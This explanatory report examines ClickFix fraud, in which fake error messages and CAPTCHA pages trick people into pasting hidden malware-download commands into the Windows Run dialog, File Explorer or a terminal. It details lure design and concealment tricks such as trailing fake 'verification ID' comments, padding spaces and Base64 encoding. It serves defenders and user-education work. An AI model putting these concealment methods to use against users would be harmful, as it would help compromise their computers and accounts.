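# ClickFix attacks and what they show about people's ability to judge computer commands

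## What ClickFix is and what it asks people to do

ClickFix is a form of online fraud in which a web page or an email persuades a person to run a harmful command on their own computer. The page presents the command as the fix for an error, or as a step in proving that the visitor is human. The person pastes the command where the page tells them to and presses Enter, and the computer downloads malware. Often this is an infostealer, a program that collects passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Some security companies call the technique paste-and-run. *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (Palmer, 2026) reported research by the security company ReliaQuest that ranked ClickFix first among the ways criminals deliver malware.

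In older email attacks, the victim opened a harmful file, which the mail filter, browser and antivirus program could each inspect first. A ClickFix victim may receive only text and instructions, and starts the harmful program themselves. Proofpoint's *From Clipboard to Compromise*, an early report from a company that filters email for businesses, notes that security software has trouble inspecting copied text and that the command has no direct link to any file. Much of the defence therefore depends on the user.

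### Commands, terminals and the clipboard

Most people operate a computer by clicking, but they can also type commands, which are lines of text that tell the computer to do something. For example, typing `mkdir Recipes` makes a folder named Recipes, just as choosing "New folder" from a menu would. One line can hold several instructions, such as to download a file from a particular address and then open it, and the computer can carry them out without showing anything on the screen.

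People type commands into a terminal. The terminal itself is only the window, and a second program inside it, the shell, interprets the command and returns the result, as TechTarget explains. PowerShell is a Windows shell that runs inside Microsoft's Windows Terminal, and Macs have an application named Terminal. In everyday speech, "terminal" means both the window and the shell.

A shorter way to run a command on Windows is to press the Windows key and R, which opens the Run dialog, a small box that runs one line of text. Typing `notepad` there and pressing Enter opens the Notepad program. The same box can start PowerShell and give it instructions, as long as the whole line is no longer than about 259 characters. System administrators know the Run dialog well, but Microsoft assesses in its study of ClickFix that the attackers are counting on most of their targets not knowing what it is for.

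A computer's clipboard temporarily stores copied text. People usually fill it by selecting words and choosing "Copy", but a web page can also fill it when a visitor clicks a button. This is an ordinary browser feature. *Unblocking clipboard access*, a web.dev guide for web developers, demonstrates it with a harmless script that copies the page's own address. People don't see the clipboard's contents until they paste them somewhere.

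A pasted command can do so much because it runs with the user's own permissions. When someone logs on, Windows checks the password and creates an access token, which records who the user is and what the account may do. According to Microsoft's documentation for programmers, every process (running program) that works on the user's behalf carries a copy of that token. The token identifies the account but doesn't record who wrote the command or whether the user understood it. So a command from a fraudulent page can generally open whatever the user can, including private documents and much of what the browser has stored.

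Some attacks ask the victim to lift the limits on an ordinary account. One page from spring 2024 told visitors to open PowerShell as an administrator, which makes Windows ask for confirmation. In a Mac campaign that began in late May 2025, the command asked for the user's password repeatedly until the user typed the right one, then used it to remove the mark macOS uses to recognise a downloaded file. Even without the password, a command typed into Terminal can avoid several checks that macOS makes on downloaded applications, including the developer signature check and notarization, which is Apple's own screening of software (Microsoft, 2026).

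### One attack, step by step

In June 2025 Microsoft observed a campaign that impersonated the US Social Security Administration, the agency that pays American state pensions. It is a good example because the person targeted could have stopped it at nearly every stage.

1. An email arrives about a problem with the recipient's social security statement. The sender's domain is a real Brazilian one that the attackers have hacked, and the footer links to the agency's real social media accounts. (Other campaigns need no email. An advertisement on a film-streaming site opens the fraudulent page in a new tab, or a hacked website displays it to anyone who visits.) The recipient can ignore the message and go to the agency's website independently.

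2. The recipient clicks a button labelled "Download Statement". Security training often tells people to hover over a link and check where it leads. Here that check is little help, because the button points to a Google advertising address that forwards the visitor elsewhere. Someone who expects a government link might still hesitate.

3. A convincing copy of the agency's home page appears, blurred, behind a box that asks the visitor to prove that they are human. The web address ends in .es, the ending for Spain. A visitor who notices can close the tab, and the attack is over.

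4. The visitor clicks to begin the check. On pages of this type, that click puts the command on the clipboard. Microsoft took apart the code of one from May 2025, which imitated the human check of Cloudflare, a company that guards many real websites. Ticking the box started a spinning animation, and meanwhile a script copied the command. Nothing has run at this point. A visitor who gives up now has clicked on a fraudulent page and has not infected the computer.

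5. The page gives its instructions, beginning with the Windows key and R. The visitor has to leave the browser and open a part of Windows that has nothing to do with websites. Microsoft's advice to users is that no legitimate verification step requires pasting a command into a terminal, and the same reasoning covers the Run dialog. A person who knows that rule can stop here without having seen the command.

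6. The visitor presses Ctrl and V, and the command appears in the box, or at least part of it does. This is the first moment at which the person can look at it. Proofpoint's analysts thought that some victims would have second thoughts on seeing the text and press Cancel.

7. The visitor presses Enter. This is the last decision, and Windows now runs the command with the visitor's permissions.

8. The command downloads and starts ScreenConnect, a legitimate program for remote technical support. It can give the attackers full control of the machine, so that they can copy files, add more malware or watch what the user does. In other campaigns the download is more often an infostealer named Lumma Stealer, and the malware frequently loads straight into memory without leaving a program file on the disk.

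The ability to read a command matters only at steps 6 and 7. At each earlier step, a retired teacher could refuse for the same reasons as a software engineer: the email was unexpected, the address was wrong, or a website's instructions should not involve the Run dialog.

When the instructions lead to a PowerShell window instead, pasting the command and running it can become a single decision. Proofpoint found that opening PowerShell takes more effort, but in the attacks it examined, one right-click then pasted and ran the command, leaving no chance to review it first. TA571, a criminal group that sends bulk email for other criminals, also removed the words about copying and pasting from its instructions, so a victim could follow them to the end without knowing that the clipboard held anything.

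Some versions require victims to copy the command by hand. Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, from November 2024, describes emails with no link or attachment, only a request to run an encoded command as a security update for unnamed "software". Proofpoint's analysts expected this version to be less effective, since people may hesitate to copy an unreadable line, but did not measure whether it was.

### Origin, name and spread

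TA571 also sent the first campaign that Proofpoint saw, on 1 March 2024, with over 100,000 messages to thousands of organisations worldwide. Each message had an attachment that opened as a page resembling Microsoft Word. The page showed an error message about a missing "Word Online" extension and a button labelled "How to fix". Clicking the button copied a PowerShell command and replaced the error message with instructions for running it.

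In early April a second group, ClearFake, adopted the same method. ClearFake plants code in legitimate websites, and visitors to those websites now saw a warning that they had to install a "root certificate" for the site to display correctly. Proofpoint found no sign that the two groups were working together, though each was clearly borrowing from the other.

The name came from a third, much less successful operation. In mid-April 2024, researchers found hacked websites that showed a message about a faulty browser update, and Proofpoint called this cluster of activity ClickFix. Within days of the discovery, the address that supplied the malware went offline, so the message still appeared on the hacked sites but could not infect anyone. By 15 May, ClearFake's code had replaced it. As other criminals took up the method, Proofpoint and other companies began to use "ClickFix" for the technique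 itself.

Some sources date ClickFix to before March 2024. Recorded Future's *ClickFix Campaigns Targeting Windows and macOS* (2026) places the first documented case in late 2023, and Rogers, in *ClickFix and the New Era of Social Engineering*, dates it to about 19 October 2023. The dates may differ partly because of what each source counts as ClickFix, since Rogers treats it as a variant of the wider ClearFake campaign. Proofpoint's March 2024 date has the advantage of being based on a campaign that the company describes in detail.

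MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains a list of attack methods that security teams use as a common vocabulary. MITRE's *User Execution* (2025) classifies ClickFix under T1204.004, "Malicious Copy and Paste", which has been on the list since 18 March 2025. The entry covers any attack on Windows, macOS or Linux that relies on a user copying and pasting code to make it run. ClickFix is its main example, and is distinguished by presenting the code as a helpful solution.

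By August 2026 Microsoft had confirmed more than 250 web domains in a single ClickFix operation aimed at Macs. State-backed groups had also adopted the technique. Proofpoint's *Around the World in 90 Days* found North Korean, Iranian and Russian groups using it between October 2024 and January 2025. In July 2026 The Record's *Sandworm hackers have a CAPTCHA trick for Ukrainians* reported that a Russian military intelligence unit was using it on more than ten hacked websites.

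### Four things that the word "fooled" runs together

A poor understanding of computers may not explain why all these victims were fooled, because similar tricks work without a computer. For example, a man in a gas company's jacket rings a doorbell, says he needs a signature before he can check the meter, and holds out a form. The householder signs it, but the form is really a contract with a more expensive supplier.

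Attention is whether she looked at the form at all. Comprehension is whether she could have said, at least roughly, what it committed her to. Trust in the source is whether she signed because the gas company seemed to be asking, regardless of what was on the form. Compliance is whether she signed, and it is the only one of the four that can be seen on the form itself.

The signature doesn't show why a householder signed the form, but the remedy depends on the reason. A plain-language summary at the top would help if she read the form and got lost, but not if she didn't read it. If she relied on the caller's jacket, phoning the gas company would have protected her without her reading the form. Her neighbour may understand contracts no better than she does, but he is safe because he never signs anything at the door.

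In a ClickFix attack, the victim authorizes the command by pressing Enter. Investigators can often recover exactly what the victim pasted, because Windows keeps a history of the lines people have run from the Run dialog. The history does not show whether the victim read the line or what they thought it was. Clicks on the fraudulent page are even less informative, since the click at step 4 only copies the command to the clipboard. The useful measure is the compliance rate, which is the share of people who ran the command out of all those who saw the false message.

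People can also paste a command for several reasons at once. In early 2025 a North Korean group that Proofpoint tracks wrote to specialists on North Korean affairs, in one case posing as a Japanese diplomat who wanted to arrange a meeting with the ambassador. After some friendly correspondence, the attackers sent their target to a page with a "register" button, which produced a registration code that contained the command and was to be pasted into a terminal. A target who pasted it might have been unable to read PowerShell, but the correspondence had also given them a reason to trust the request, and people seldom study a registration code before they paste it.

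Someone who runs a harmful command may not have looked at it, may have looked but not understood it, or may have believed the wrong source. The reason matters for AI agents, which are AI systems that act on a computer, for example by running commands, because many of them ask the user to approve a proposed action first. If people run ClickFix commands because they cannot tell what a command does, their approval of an agent's command is weak evidence that it is safe. If they run them because a false message gave a harmless explanation for the command, the value of their approval depends largely on who writes the explanation they see.

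## How the lure gives the command a false meaning

A ClickFix page shows visitors a false message, which security companies call the lure. The message says that a document won't open, or that a website must check they are human, and then lists the keys to press. Proofpoint's analysts thought the lure clever because it presents the problem and the solution together, so a person may act at once without considering the risk.

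Someone who believes the lure thinks they know what the command does before they see it. They are wrong, but they may see no reason to check. This is a plausible explanation of why ClickFix works, and most of the evidence for it comes from the lures themselves.

### Errors that need a repair

The "Word Online" message of March 2024 imitated a common office problem, a file that won't open because the computer lacks some component. Anyone who believed the message would have thought the keystrokes installed the missing extension. The "How to fix" button led to a harmful command. Next to it, an "Auto-fix" button opened a Windows folder containing a harmful file named "fix.msi" or "fix.vbs". Real software often offers a manual and an automatic repair in the same way, and a victim would have understood both buttons as ways to install the extension.

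The "root certificate" in ClearFake's warning is a real type of file. It helps a computer decide which websites' proofs of identity to accept, and some employers ask their staff to install one. Many people have seen a browser warning about certificates without learning what a certificate is. They are unlikely to know that a website shouldn't need a new one to display its text, and they would take the keystrokes for a routine installation.

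In ClearFake's campaigns of May 2024, the attackers kept up the pretence after the command had run. Their script displayed a decoy message and cleared the computer's record of recently looked-up web addresses, which is a standard remedy for pages that won't load. Microsoft found criminals selling a ClickFix kit on hacker forums that included an option to show the victim a decoy PDF afterwards. A victim who waited to see whether the "fix" had worked could therefore have believed that it had.

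Other early pages faked a crash by copying "Aw, Snap!", the message that Google's Chrome browser displays when a page crashes. Huntress' *Dissecting CrashFix* describes a campaign from January 2026 in which the criminals crashed the browser for real. The victim was searching for an ad blocker and clicked on an advertisement for NexShield, an add-on in Google's official store that was almost an exact copy of a well-known ad blocker. The add-on did nothing noticeable for an hour, then overloaded the browser until it froze. When the user forced the browser to close and reopened it, a pop-up stated that the browser had "stopped abnormally" and offered a scan. The scan reported security issues and instructed the user to fix them by opening the Run dialog, pasting and pressing Enter. Even if the user closed the pop-up, a timer crashed the browser again within ten minutes, and the crashes continued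 until the user ran the command or removed the add-on.

The victim of CrashFix thinks the keystrokes will repair the browser, and has better reason to think so than the reader of the "Word Online" message, because the browser really is broken. The victim just can't see the cause, and Microsoft (2026) pointed out that the delay makes it hard to connect the trouble with the add-on.

Some attackers exploit a problem the victim already has. Microsoft has also found harmful commands on blogs and similar sites, posted as advice for Mac owners who want, for example, to free up disk space. These readers are already looking for instructions. Genuine help pages sometimes ask people to paste a command into Terminal, so even the last step of the lure resembles real advice.

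In its *Security Brief*, Proofpoint also guesses that people follow the instructions because they like to be independent, and a problem that comes with its own solution lets them deal with it without calling the IT department. If so, the repair lures would appeal to conscientious people as well as careless ones, but Proofpoint inferred this motive from the design of the pages and did not ask any victims.

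### Proving that you are human

A CAPTCHA is a small test, such as ticking a box or picking out pictures of traffic lights, that a website uses to tell people from automated programs. Websites have used CAPTCHAs widely since about 2003. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) followed more than 3,600 people for 13 months as they created accounts or recovered passwords at a large public university, and found that people got better at the tick-box version with repetition. *"Prove you're human" just became the attack* (UT Austin RSOC, 2026), a warning to Texas colleges and state agencies, calls completing a CAPTCHA a ritual that almost nobody questions.

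In a fake CAPTCHA, the victim thinks that the keystrokes complete the test. CAPTCHAs may be especially easy to extend in this way, because few people know why ticking a box should prove that they are human. A request to press certain keys in a certain order may seem no stranger than a request to find the traffic lights. With a fake repair, a person might wonder what a certificate has to do with a blank page, because a repair ought to make some sense.

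The imitation check also doesn't require a story about a fault, so attackers can put it in front of anything. Proofpoint traced it to video-streaming websites in August 2024. In mid-September a security researcher published a demonstration kit, and within days criminals were using it in email campaigns. They placed the check behind a false security warning from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and behind messages from a Swiss online marketplace. Microsoft found it on a page made to look like the entrance to a Discord chat group. On some hacked websites, visitors briefly see the real page they came for before the check replaces it.

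The imitation Social Security site of June 2025 shows how the false meaning builds up. The email gave recipients a reason to act, and its "Download Statement" button led them to expect a download. Microsoft interprets the blurred copy of the agency's home page as a way to create familiarity and trust. The blurred page also made what visitors wanted appear to be just behind the check. A check is reasonable there, since access to a website with people's pension records should be restricted.

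The instructions came next, as the remaining steps of the check. A visitor who wondered why they were pressing the Windows key and R could have answered that they had to finish the check to reach the site and get the statement. That reasoning was sensible, but it didn't cover what the command would do, which the attackers had not described at all. The visitor had been expecting a download since the email, and the command did download something when it ran, but it was the attackers' remote-control program.

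### Pages that appear to be broken

ErrTraffic is a ClickFix attack kit that a seller called LenAI offered for $800 on Russian-language crime forums. Hudson Rock's *The Industrialization of "ClickFix"* (2025) first described it. The kit's reported success rate of nearly 60% measures how many people clicked a button, not how many ran a command. Censys' *ErrTraffic* explains the mechanism in detail because Censys, a company that maps the internet's servers, found a badly configured copy of the kit and obtained its source code.

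The buyer adds one line of code to a hacked website. When someone visits, a script identifies their browser, operating system and language, and checks that they are not in one of the countries the criminals avoid. About a second later, the script makes the page look broken. It replaces the words with a jumble of accented letters, Cyrillic characters and solid blocks, tilts the layout, drains the colour, and makes the page jitter when the mouse moves. If more text loads, the script scrambles that too. Only a box stays readable, with a message in the visitor's own language that the computer lacks a font or that the browser is out of date. The browser version of the message shows the icon of the visitor's browser.

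In the newest version Censys examined, the box could also contain instructions for opening a terminal, pasting and pressing Enter. The victim thinks this installs the font. Anyone who has opened a document and found little squares in place of letters will recognize the problem. As with CrashFix, visitors can see the damage themselves, so they don't have to take the message on trust. Other people can open the same website and find nothing wrong, so its owner may not learn of the problem for weeks. By March 2026, according to Trinity Cyber, LenAI's themes also included the blue screen that Windows displays after a serious crash, and a set of Mac errors.

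The trick is much older than ClickFix. Proofpoint's *EITest Nabbing Chrome Users with a "Chrome Font" Social Engineering Scheme* describes hacked websites in January 2017 that showed certain Chrome users rows of question-mark symbols in place of the text. A box displayed a message that the font "HoeflerText" was missing, and clicking the X did not close it. The "Update" button downloaded a file, which the victim then had to open.

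Criminals used the missing-font story in 2017 to get people to open a file and, about nine years later, to run a command. The 2017 attack involved no command for people to judge. Neither report measured how many visitors followed the instructions, so the comparison can't show that the story worked equally well both times. It does show that attackers treat the story and the action as separate parts.

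### A pop-up that kept coming back

Cyber Centaurs, a firm that investigates computer break-ins, described a case in which belief in the story may have mattered very little. The victim followed a link in a business associate's email to an article on a genuine trade publication's website. An advertising network, not the publication, supplied a pop-up about a "certificate installation". It reappeared when the victim dismissed it, and after several failed attempts to get rid of it, the victim followed the instructions. The attackers then had access to the computer for nearly three weeks.

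This person's first judgement was right, and they acted on it more than once. Cyber Centaurs did not report what the user thought the certificate was for. The repetition may have made the message seem official. Or the user may have stopped caring what it was and wanted to read the article, in which case the keystrokes meant "make this go away". The pop-up was part of the page, so closing the tab would probably have removed it. Knowing that would probably have helped a user who only wanted to read the article more than a better knowledge of commands.

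CrashFix and the 2017 font box both put pressure on people who tried to refuse by making them refuse repeatedly, whereas giving in took only one decision.

### What people think when a screen misbehaves

Most of these lures depend on people taking strange behaviour for a fault rather than an attack. An experiment on a different subject offers a little evidence that they do. *Hacking in the Blind* (Malisa, Kostiainen and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would notice if a hidden device altered what they entered into a medical machine. Of the 1,200 people recruited online, 987 finished. Each participant used an imitation of the program doctors use to set pacemakers, and had to find a particular patient, copy three settings and press a button to program the pacemaker.

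During the task, the software changed one of the settings. For about half the participants, it did this shortly after they entered the value and left the wrong value on the screen. The attack succeeded against 6 to 12% of these people when the setting was a slider, and against 37 to 50% when it was a number in a text box. For the rest, the software made the change after they clicked the final button, and the correct value returned almost immediately. Between 90 and 96% of them let the wrong setting through.

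In optional comments, two participants mentioned values that changed by themselves, and both blamed a software fault. Nobody who commented suspected an attack. Another participant reasoned that the program had reported success, "so I assume I did it correctly".

Two comments are too few to support a strong conclusion, and nobody asked the participants whether they suspected tampering. The instructions described an experimental device with no real patient attached, so a bug was the sensible guess. The participants were not medical staff and had never used the program before. There was also no lure or command, and nobody tried to persuade them of anything. The experiment does not show how many people would believe a false error message, let alone act on one. At most, it fits the idea that people who have no particular reason to expect an attack think of a bug first. The slider figures are firmer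 evidence and reflect better on the participants, since most people corrected a wrong value that stayed visible.

### Does the explanation replace the question?

If the account at the start of this section is right, victims think they already know what the command does, so they don't ask. The design of the attacks supports this account, since the explanation comes before the command in each lure, and in some the attackers add a reassuring sign afterwards. If asked what they were doing, many of these victims might have confidently answered that they were installing a font.

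But no one did stop them, and the traces on an infected computer do not record what they were thinking. The user with the recurring pop-up may have run the command without believing the explanation. A proper test would give people the same harmless command with and without a false explanation, and ask what they expected it to do. None of the investigations described here did that. It is fair to conclude that the attackers offer an explanation of what the command does, but not yet that this explanation is why people fail to ask.

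In one campaign, the instructions should have made Mac users doubt the lure's explanation. The password-stealing Mac campaign of late May 2025 imitated Spectrum, an American cable and internet company. When a Mac user clicked "Alternative Verification", the site correctly put a Mac command on the clipboard. But CloudSEK, a security company, found that the site gave everyone the same instructions, beginning "Press & hold the Windows Key + R". Apple's keyboards have no Windows key, and Macs have no Run dialog. ThreatDown's *Atomic Stealer now using clipboard hijacking to target Macs* explains that the usual Windows steps don't work on Macs. The nearest equivalent, Command and R, reloads the page in most browsers.

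A careful reader would have noticed that the instructions were for a different kind of computer, without understanding the command or even seeing it. To be infected, a Mac user had to work out that the text belonged in Terminal, open Terminal and paste it there. Anyone who did this was thinking quite hard about how to carry out the instructions, and had in effect corrected the attackers' mistake. Neither CloudSEK nor Microsoft reported how many people did this, so the campaign is not evidence that users will follow whatever instructions they are given. Some may have seen the mismatch and excused it, since Mac owners are used to help pages written for Windows.

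Other campaigns contain similar mistakes. In October 2024, Proofpoint saw emails in Ukrainian that led to a verification page in English. But attackers can correct such mistakes. *How ClickFix Uses Fake CAPTCHAs to Compromise Users*, from the security company CybelAngel, describes a later case in which one of the company's analysts encountered a fake check on a Mac, on a page the analyst had every reason to open. The tick-box looked normal, and the instructions correctly named Terminal and the Mac's keys for pasting. The attack was recognizable because a website was telling a visitor to use Terminal at all.

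## What the victim can see of the command

A victim who doubted the lure's explanation could check it against the command, but the command is hard to see. The web page usually copies it to the clipboard without displaying it in the browser, and the box where the victim pastes it may show only the last few words.

### How the command reaches the clipboard

The attackers' page copies the command to the victim's clipboard. In *You Definitely Don't Want to CopyPaste This*, Google researchers Lenz and Dasilva (2025) analysed more than three million fake CAPTCHA pages built from over 20 kits. Every kit they knew of relied on this method.

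In Chrome and other browsers built on the same software, a page needs the visitor's permission to write to the clipboard. Malwarebytes' *Fake CAPTCHA websites hijack your clipboard to install information stealers* (2025) explains that ticking the false "I'm not a robot" box counts as giving that permission. The visitor therefore agrees without seeing what the page will copy.

The instructions don't have to mention copying or pasting. After TA571 removed those words, its instructions were just a list of keys to press. People who use Ctrl+V every day will guess that they are pasting something, but others may think the text comes from the computer itself. The instructions that Malwarebytes recorded in March 2025 called the Run dialog "the verification windows", so the text would have seemed to appear as part of the verification.

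Victims who grew suspicious after running the command could not always paste it into a document to read it, because some attacks cleared the clipboard. Two of the commands Proofpoint recovered from TA571's campaigns in May 2024 replaced the clipboard's contents with a blank, and ClearFake's script from the same month also emptied it.

### A PowerShell window or the Run dialog

How much of the command the victim sees depends on where they are told to paste it. In the attacks Proofpoint examined, a right-click in PowerShell pasted and ran the command at once, while the Run dialog displayed the text until the victim pressed Enter, giving them time to reconsider. The Run dialog is also quicker to use, with only four actions: clicking the page's button, pressing one key combination to open the box, pressing another to paste, and pressing Enter.

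Many attackers moved to the Run dialog, even though PowerShell looks better on this comparison for an attacker who fears that people will read the command. Microsoft suggests that a warning in Windows Terminal about pasting several lines may have deterred some early victims. Microsoft also says that attackers can count on most people not knowing the Run dialog. If that is right, the pause before Enter is less of a safeguard than it seems, because a person who doesn't know that the box starts programs has no reason to read its text as an instruction.

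Microsoft inferred this from how the attacks work and did not test how many people recognise the box. *FileFix*, from the security company Kaspersky, offers some indirect support, as it says typical office employees need the Run dialog extremely rarely.

MalwareTech's *Passively Downloading Malware Payloads Via Image Caching* (2025) reports that the box's limit of 259 characters leads many attackers to use a simple command that only downloads the next part of the attack. Even a short command may not be fully visible, because the box shows far fewer than 259 characters at once. Some attackers have since gone back to terminals for the extra space. Admin By Request's *Fake CAPTCHAs Are Now Aiming for Your Terminal* describes TerminalFix, a campaign that sends victims to Windows Terminal or PowerShell, where longer and more complex scripts will run.

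### The false verification ID

When the pasted text is too long for the Run dialog, only the end is visible, so the attackers finish the line with a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. In PowerShell, comments begin with a # sign.

One of the first large fake CAPTCHA kits, from August 2024, used PowerShell commands in plain text. A more elaborate kit appeared at the beginning of October. Its code builds the clipboard text from the command and a comment, which consists of a # sign, the statement "I am not a robot" and a verification number. Lenz and Dasilva found that many later kits reused its main components. They also found nearly identical code, including the comment, in pages that a suspected espionage group aimed at Ukrainian government bodies. *Beyond The Click*, by the security-monitoring software company Splunk, reports the same comment-adding function in 12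 campaigns.

On the page that Malwarebytes examined, the attackers also told victims what they were about to see. After the list of keys, they wrote "You will observe and agree", a sentence about not being a robot, and an ID number. The same sentence and number then appeared in the box, where they were the only part of the line that did nothing. A careful person who compared the box with the instructions would have found that they matched and might have felt reassured.

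Microsoft has collected several versions of these comments, including "Human, not a robot" and "Cloud identificator". Some begin with a tick symbol to reassure the victim. Genuine commands hardly ever contain one, so Microsoft gives security teams a search that looks for it in the Run dialog's history.

### A harmless example

Suppose that a page has put this line on the clipboard:

`powershell -NoExit -Command echo 'The soup is ready' # I am not a robot - Verification ID: 4471`

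The line has 95 characters, well within the Run dialog's limit. If the box has room for 40 of them (the real number depends on the screen and the font), this is what the victim sees after pasting:

`I am not a robot - Verification ID: 4471`

| Part of the line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `powershell` | Starts PowerShell |
| `-NoExit` | Keeps the window open afterwards, so that the user can read the result |
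| `-Command` | Marks what follows as an instruction to carry out |
| `echo 'The soup is ready'` | Prints the sentence between the quotation marks |
| `#` | Makes PowerShell ignore the rest of the line |
| `I am not a robot - Verification ID: 4471` | Nothing |

A novice sees plain English in the box that fits the page's instructions, and could reasonably infer that the check is almost finished. Lessons in reading PowerShell wouldn't help, because no PowerShell is visible.

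An administrator sees the same 40 characters and can't tell from them what the command will do. But they know that the Run dialog starts programs and that no legitimate website check uses it, which is enough reason to press Cancel. They may also suspect that the text continues to the left, and can press the Home key to look.

If the box showed the whole line, the two readers would differ more. The novice might notice the sentence about soup and guess that the computer will display it. They might also decide that the line as a whole proves they are human, since its longest stretch of English seems to mean that. The administrator would know that everything after the # has no effect, and could predict that the line will print one sentence and do no harm.

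An attacker would put a different instruction before the #, and the 40 visible characters would stay the same. In the typical command that Splunk analyzed, the part out of view makes PowerShell hide its window, download a second script from the internet and run it in memory. An administrator who read the whole command wouldn't know what the second script does, but would know enough to reject it, because following the website's instructions would run an unseen program in a hidden window.

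Defenders use similar harmless commands for training. On the demonstration page *FileFix (Explorer address bar)*, people copy a command that prints only the word DEMO and paste it into a different part of Windows, the File Explorer address bar.

### A command disguised as a file path

That other place is the address bar of File Explorer, the window where Windows users browse their folders. The bar normally shows a folder's location, but it can also run a command. FileFix, a variant of ClickFix that appeared in 2025, exploits this.

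A security researcher known as mr.d0x published the original demonstration. According to the news site CyberInsider, the page posed as a file-sharing portal and asked visitors to copy a file path, the text giving a file's location, into the address bar. Its "Open File Explorer" button opened the browser's file upload window and put the hidden command on the clipboard. If a visitor tried to upload a file, the page showed an alert and opened the window again.

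Criminals adopted the method with various lures. A notice from the University of California, San Francisco describes hacked websites where a button for completing a CAPTCHA opened File Explorer and copied the command. Infosecurity Magazine's *FileFix Campaign Using Steganography and Multistage Payloads* describes a fake support page for Meta, Facebook's owner, that pressed users to paste a "path" as part of an appeal.

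*Cache smuggling* (Hutchins, 2025) gives the clearest account of what a victim could see. The attacker's page imitated a compliance checker for Fortinet's VPN, which employees use to reach their company's network remotely. The page displayed the path of a program on a shared drive, but clicking the path copied a much longer text: a PowerShell command, 139 spaces, and a comment consisting of a # sign and the path. The address bar skips to the end of its text, so the spaces pushed the command out of view and left only the comment visible.

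The victim therefore saw the path on the page before copying it and in the address bar after pasting. Comparing the two is a sensible precaution, but here the only sign of anything wrong would have been the # in front of the path, which means little to people who don't use PowerShell or a similar language.

The address bar also gives attackers more space than the Run dialog does, up to 2,048 characters. MalwareTech notes that only a small part of the text is visible unless the window fills an extremely large monitor. Kaspersky explains that the victim would have to paste the text into a text file to see all of it. Will Metcalf has written a Windows program, PasteEater, that automatically displays the full text when a browser puts something suspicious on the clipboard, before the user can paste it anywhere.

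Kaspersky expects FileFix to catch more people than the original method, because File Explorer is familiar and pasting into its address bar is normal. Kaspersky gives no figures, but the argument is plausible. Some knowledge of computers might even make the disguise more convincing. As Hutchins points out, the instructions on the Fortinet page seemed only to involve opening a program that was already on the company's network, where an administrator would have had to put it. That would reassure only employees who know how shared drives work.

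### Commands that nobody can read at a glance

In other attacks the victim can see the command but can't read it because it is encoded, for example in Base64, a common way of writing data with only letters, digits and a few symbols. In Base64, "The soup is ready" becomes `VGhlIHNvdXAgaXMgcmVhZHk=`. Any free decoder will turn this back into English, but hardly anyone can read it by eye, not even most administrators.

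The PowerShell command in TA571's first campaign, in March 2024, was encoded in Base64. Recorded Future found two layers of encoding in a more recent Mac campaign, which used pages that copied the look of Apple's help site. The pages offered a command to free up storage space and claimed that it found and removed temporary files. The command was mostly one long string of digits and letters, which decoded to an instruction to download malware. Victims could see the whole command, but the only explanation they could read was the one the attackers had written.

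Attackers also have cruder ways to obscure a command. Some of the Windows commands in Recorded Future's study mix capital and small letters at random and use long, meaningless names. Microsoft has found commands split into fragments that the computer joins as it runs them. One of these commands contained the phrase "Microsoft Defender Services Secure Access", which may have been the only part a novice would recognise.

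Much of this scrambling seems to be aimed at security software, and confusing the victim may have been a by-product. Recorded Future found one page whose code included a note in Cyrillic script that the method should help get past Cloudflare's automatic analysis.

The two largest studies disagree about how elaborately attackers scramble their commands. Lenz and Dasilva of Google found that the scrambling rarely does more than hide particular words from simple searches. Recorded Future describes "highly encoded or fragmented strings" as the standard first stage of an attack. Lenz and Dasilva had a far bigger sample, while Recorded Future examined five groups of attacks, some of them more recent. Attackers may have changed their habits in between, or the five groups may not be typical. The difference matters little to the victim, because even Base64, which a specialist can easily decode, is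 unreadable at a glance.

### Hidden, unreadable or unfamiliar

The documented cases can be sorted by what prevented the victim from judging the command on sight.

| What the victim could see | Examples |
|---|---|
| The command never appeared before it ran | A right-click that pasted and ran it in PowerShell (Proofpoint); a false verification ID that filled the Run dialog (Malwarebytes); the Fortinet file path (Hutchins) |
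| The command appeared but was unreadable | The encoded "storage" command for Macs (Recorded Future) |
| The command was readable, but a novice would probably not understand it | Plain PowerShell in the kit from August 2024 (Lenz and Dasilva); short download commands on fake QuickBooks pages (Recorded Future) |

Some attacks belong in more than one row, because a command can be both encoded and out of view. How much of a readable command someone understands also depends on their technical knowledge. One command from the fake pages for QuickBooks, a popular accounting program, has fewer than 50 characters, so most or all of it would fit in the Run dialog. An administrator would recognise an instruction to download a script and run it, while a bookkeeper could probably pick out the word "powershell" and a web address among the abbreviations. A variant of the command ends with a false version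 number that includes the name of Zillow, an American property website, and a bookkeeper might take that for a routine software detail.

Most of the documented Windows campaigns since late 2024 probably hid the working part of the command. The kit that added the false ID became a model for many others, and Splunk found the kit's comment-adding function in a dozen campaigns. FileFix hides the command in much the same way. On Macs, however, Terminal displays a pasted line in full. The Mac commands in Recorded Future's study were encoded, so those victims could see the whole command but could not read it.

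This estimate for Windows is only moderately reliable because it rests on the design of the kits. None of these investigations counted campaigns by what appeared on the victim's screen, and Lenz and Dasilva did not report how many of their three million pages added a false ID. Analysts generally publish the text they recover from the clipboard, but how much of it a victim saw depended on the width of the box and whether they scrolled back. The return to terminals could also change how much victims see, since a terminal can display a long command in full if it doesn't run the command immediately.

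Victims may not read the command even when it is visible. People whose computers were infected through fake CAPTCHAs on websites they trusted told MC3, the cybercrime unit of the Michigan State Police, that they had followed the instructions without suspicion because they believed they were proving they were not robots. Some of them may have pressed Enter without reading the box.

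## How many people run the command

An attack can be common without being persuasive. If criminals show a lure to ten million people and one in a thousand runs the command, there are 10,000 victims. A campaign that fooled 10,000 of the 12,000 people it reached would have as many. Security companies publish many figures on how common the attacks are, but figures are scarce for the compliance rate, which is the share of people shown the lure who run the command, and the best-known figure given for this rate measures something else.

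### What the growth figures count

The Slovak security company ESET (2025) reported that ClickFix attacks rose by over 500% between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Attacks Surge 517% in 2025* (2025) gives the exact increase as 517%, which means there were slightly more than six times as many attacks as before. ClickFix made up nearly 8% of the attacks ESET blocked in the first half of 2025, second only to phishing.

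These figures count attacks that ESET's own security products detected, and ESET's "first half" of a year runs from December to May (ESET, 2026). The count rises if more websites carry the lure, but also if ESET gains customers or gets better at detecting the pages. It does not measure how many people ran the command, because ESET counts a detected lure whether or not the person who met it followed the instructions.

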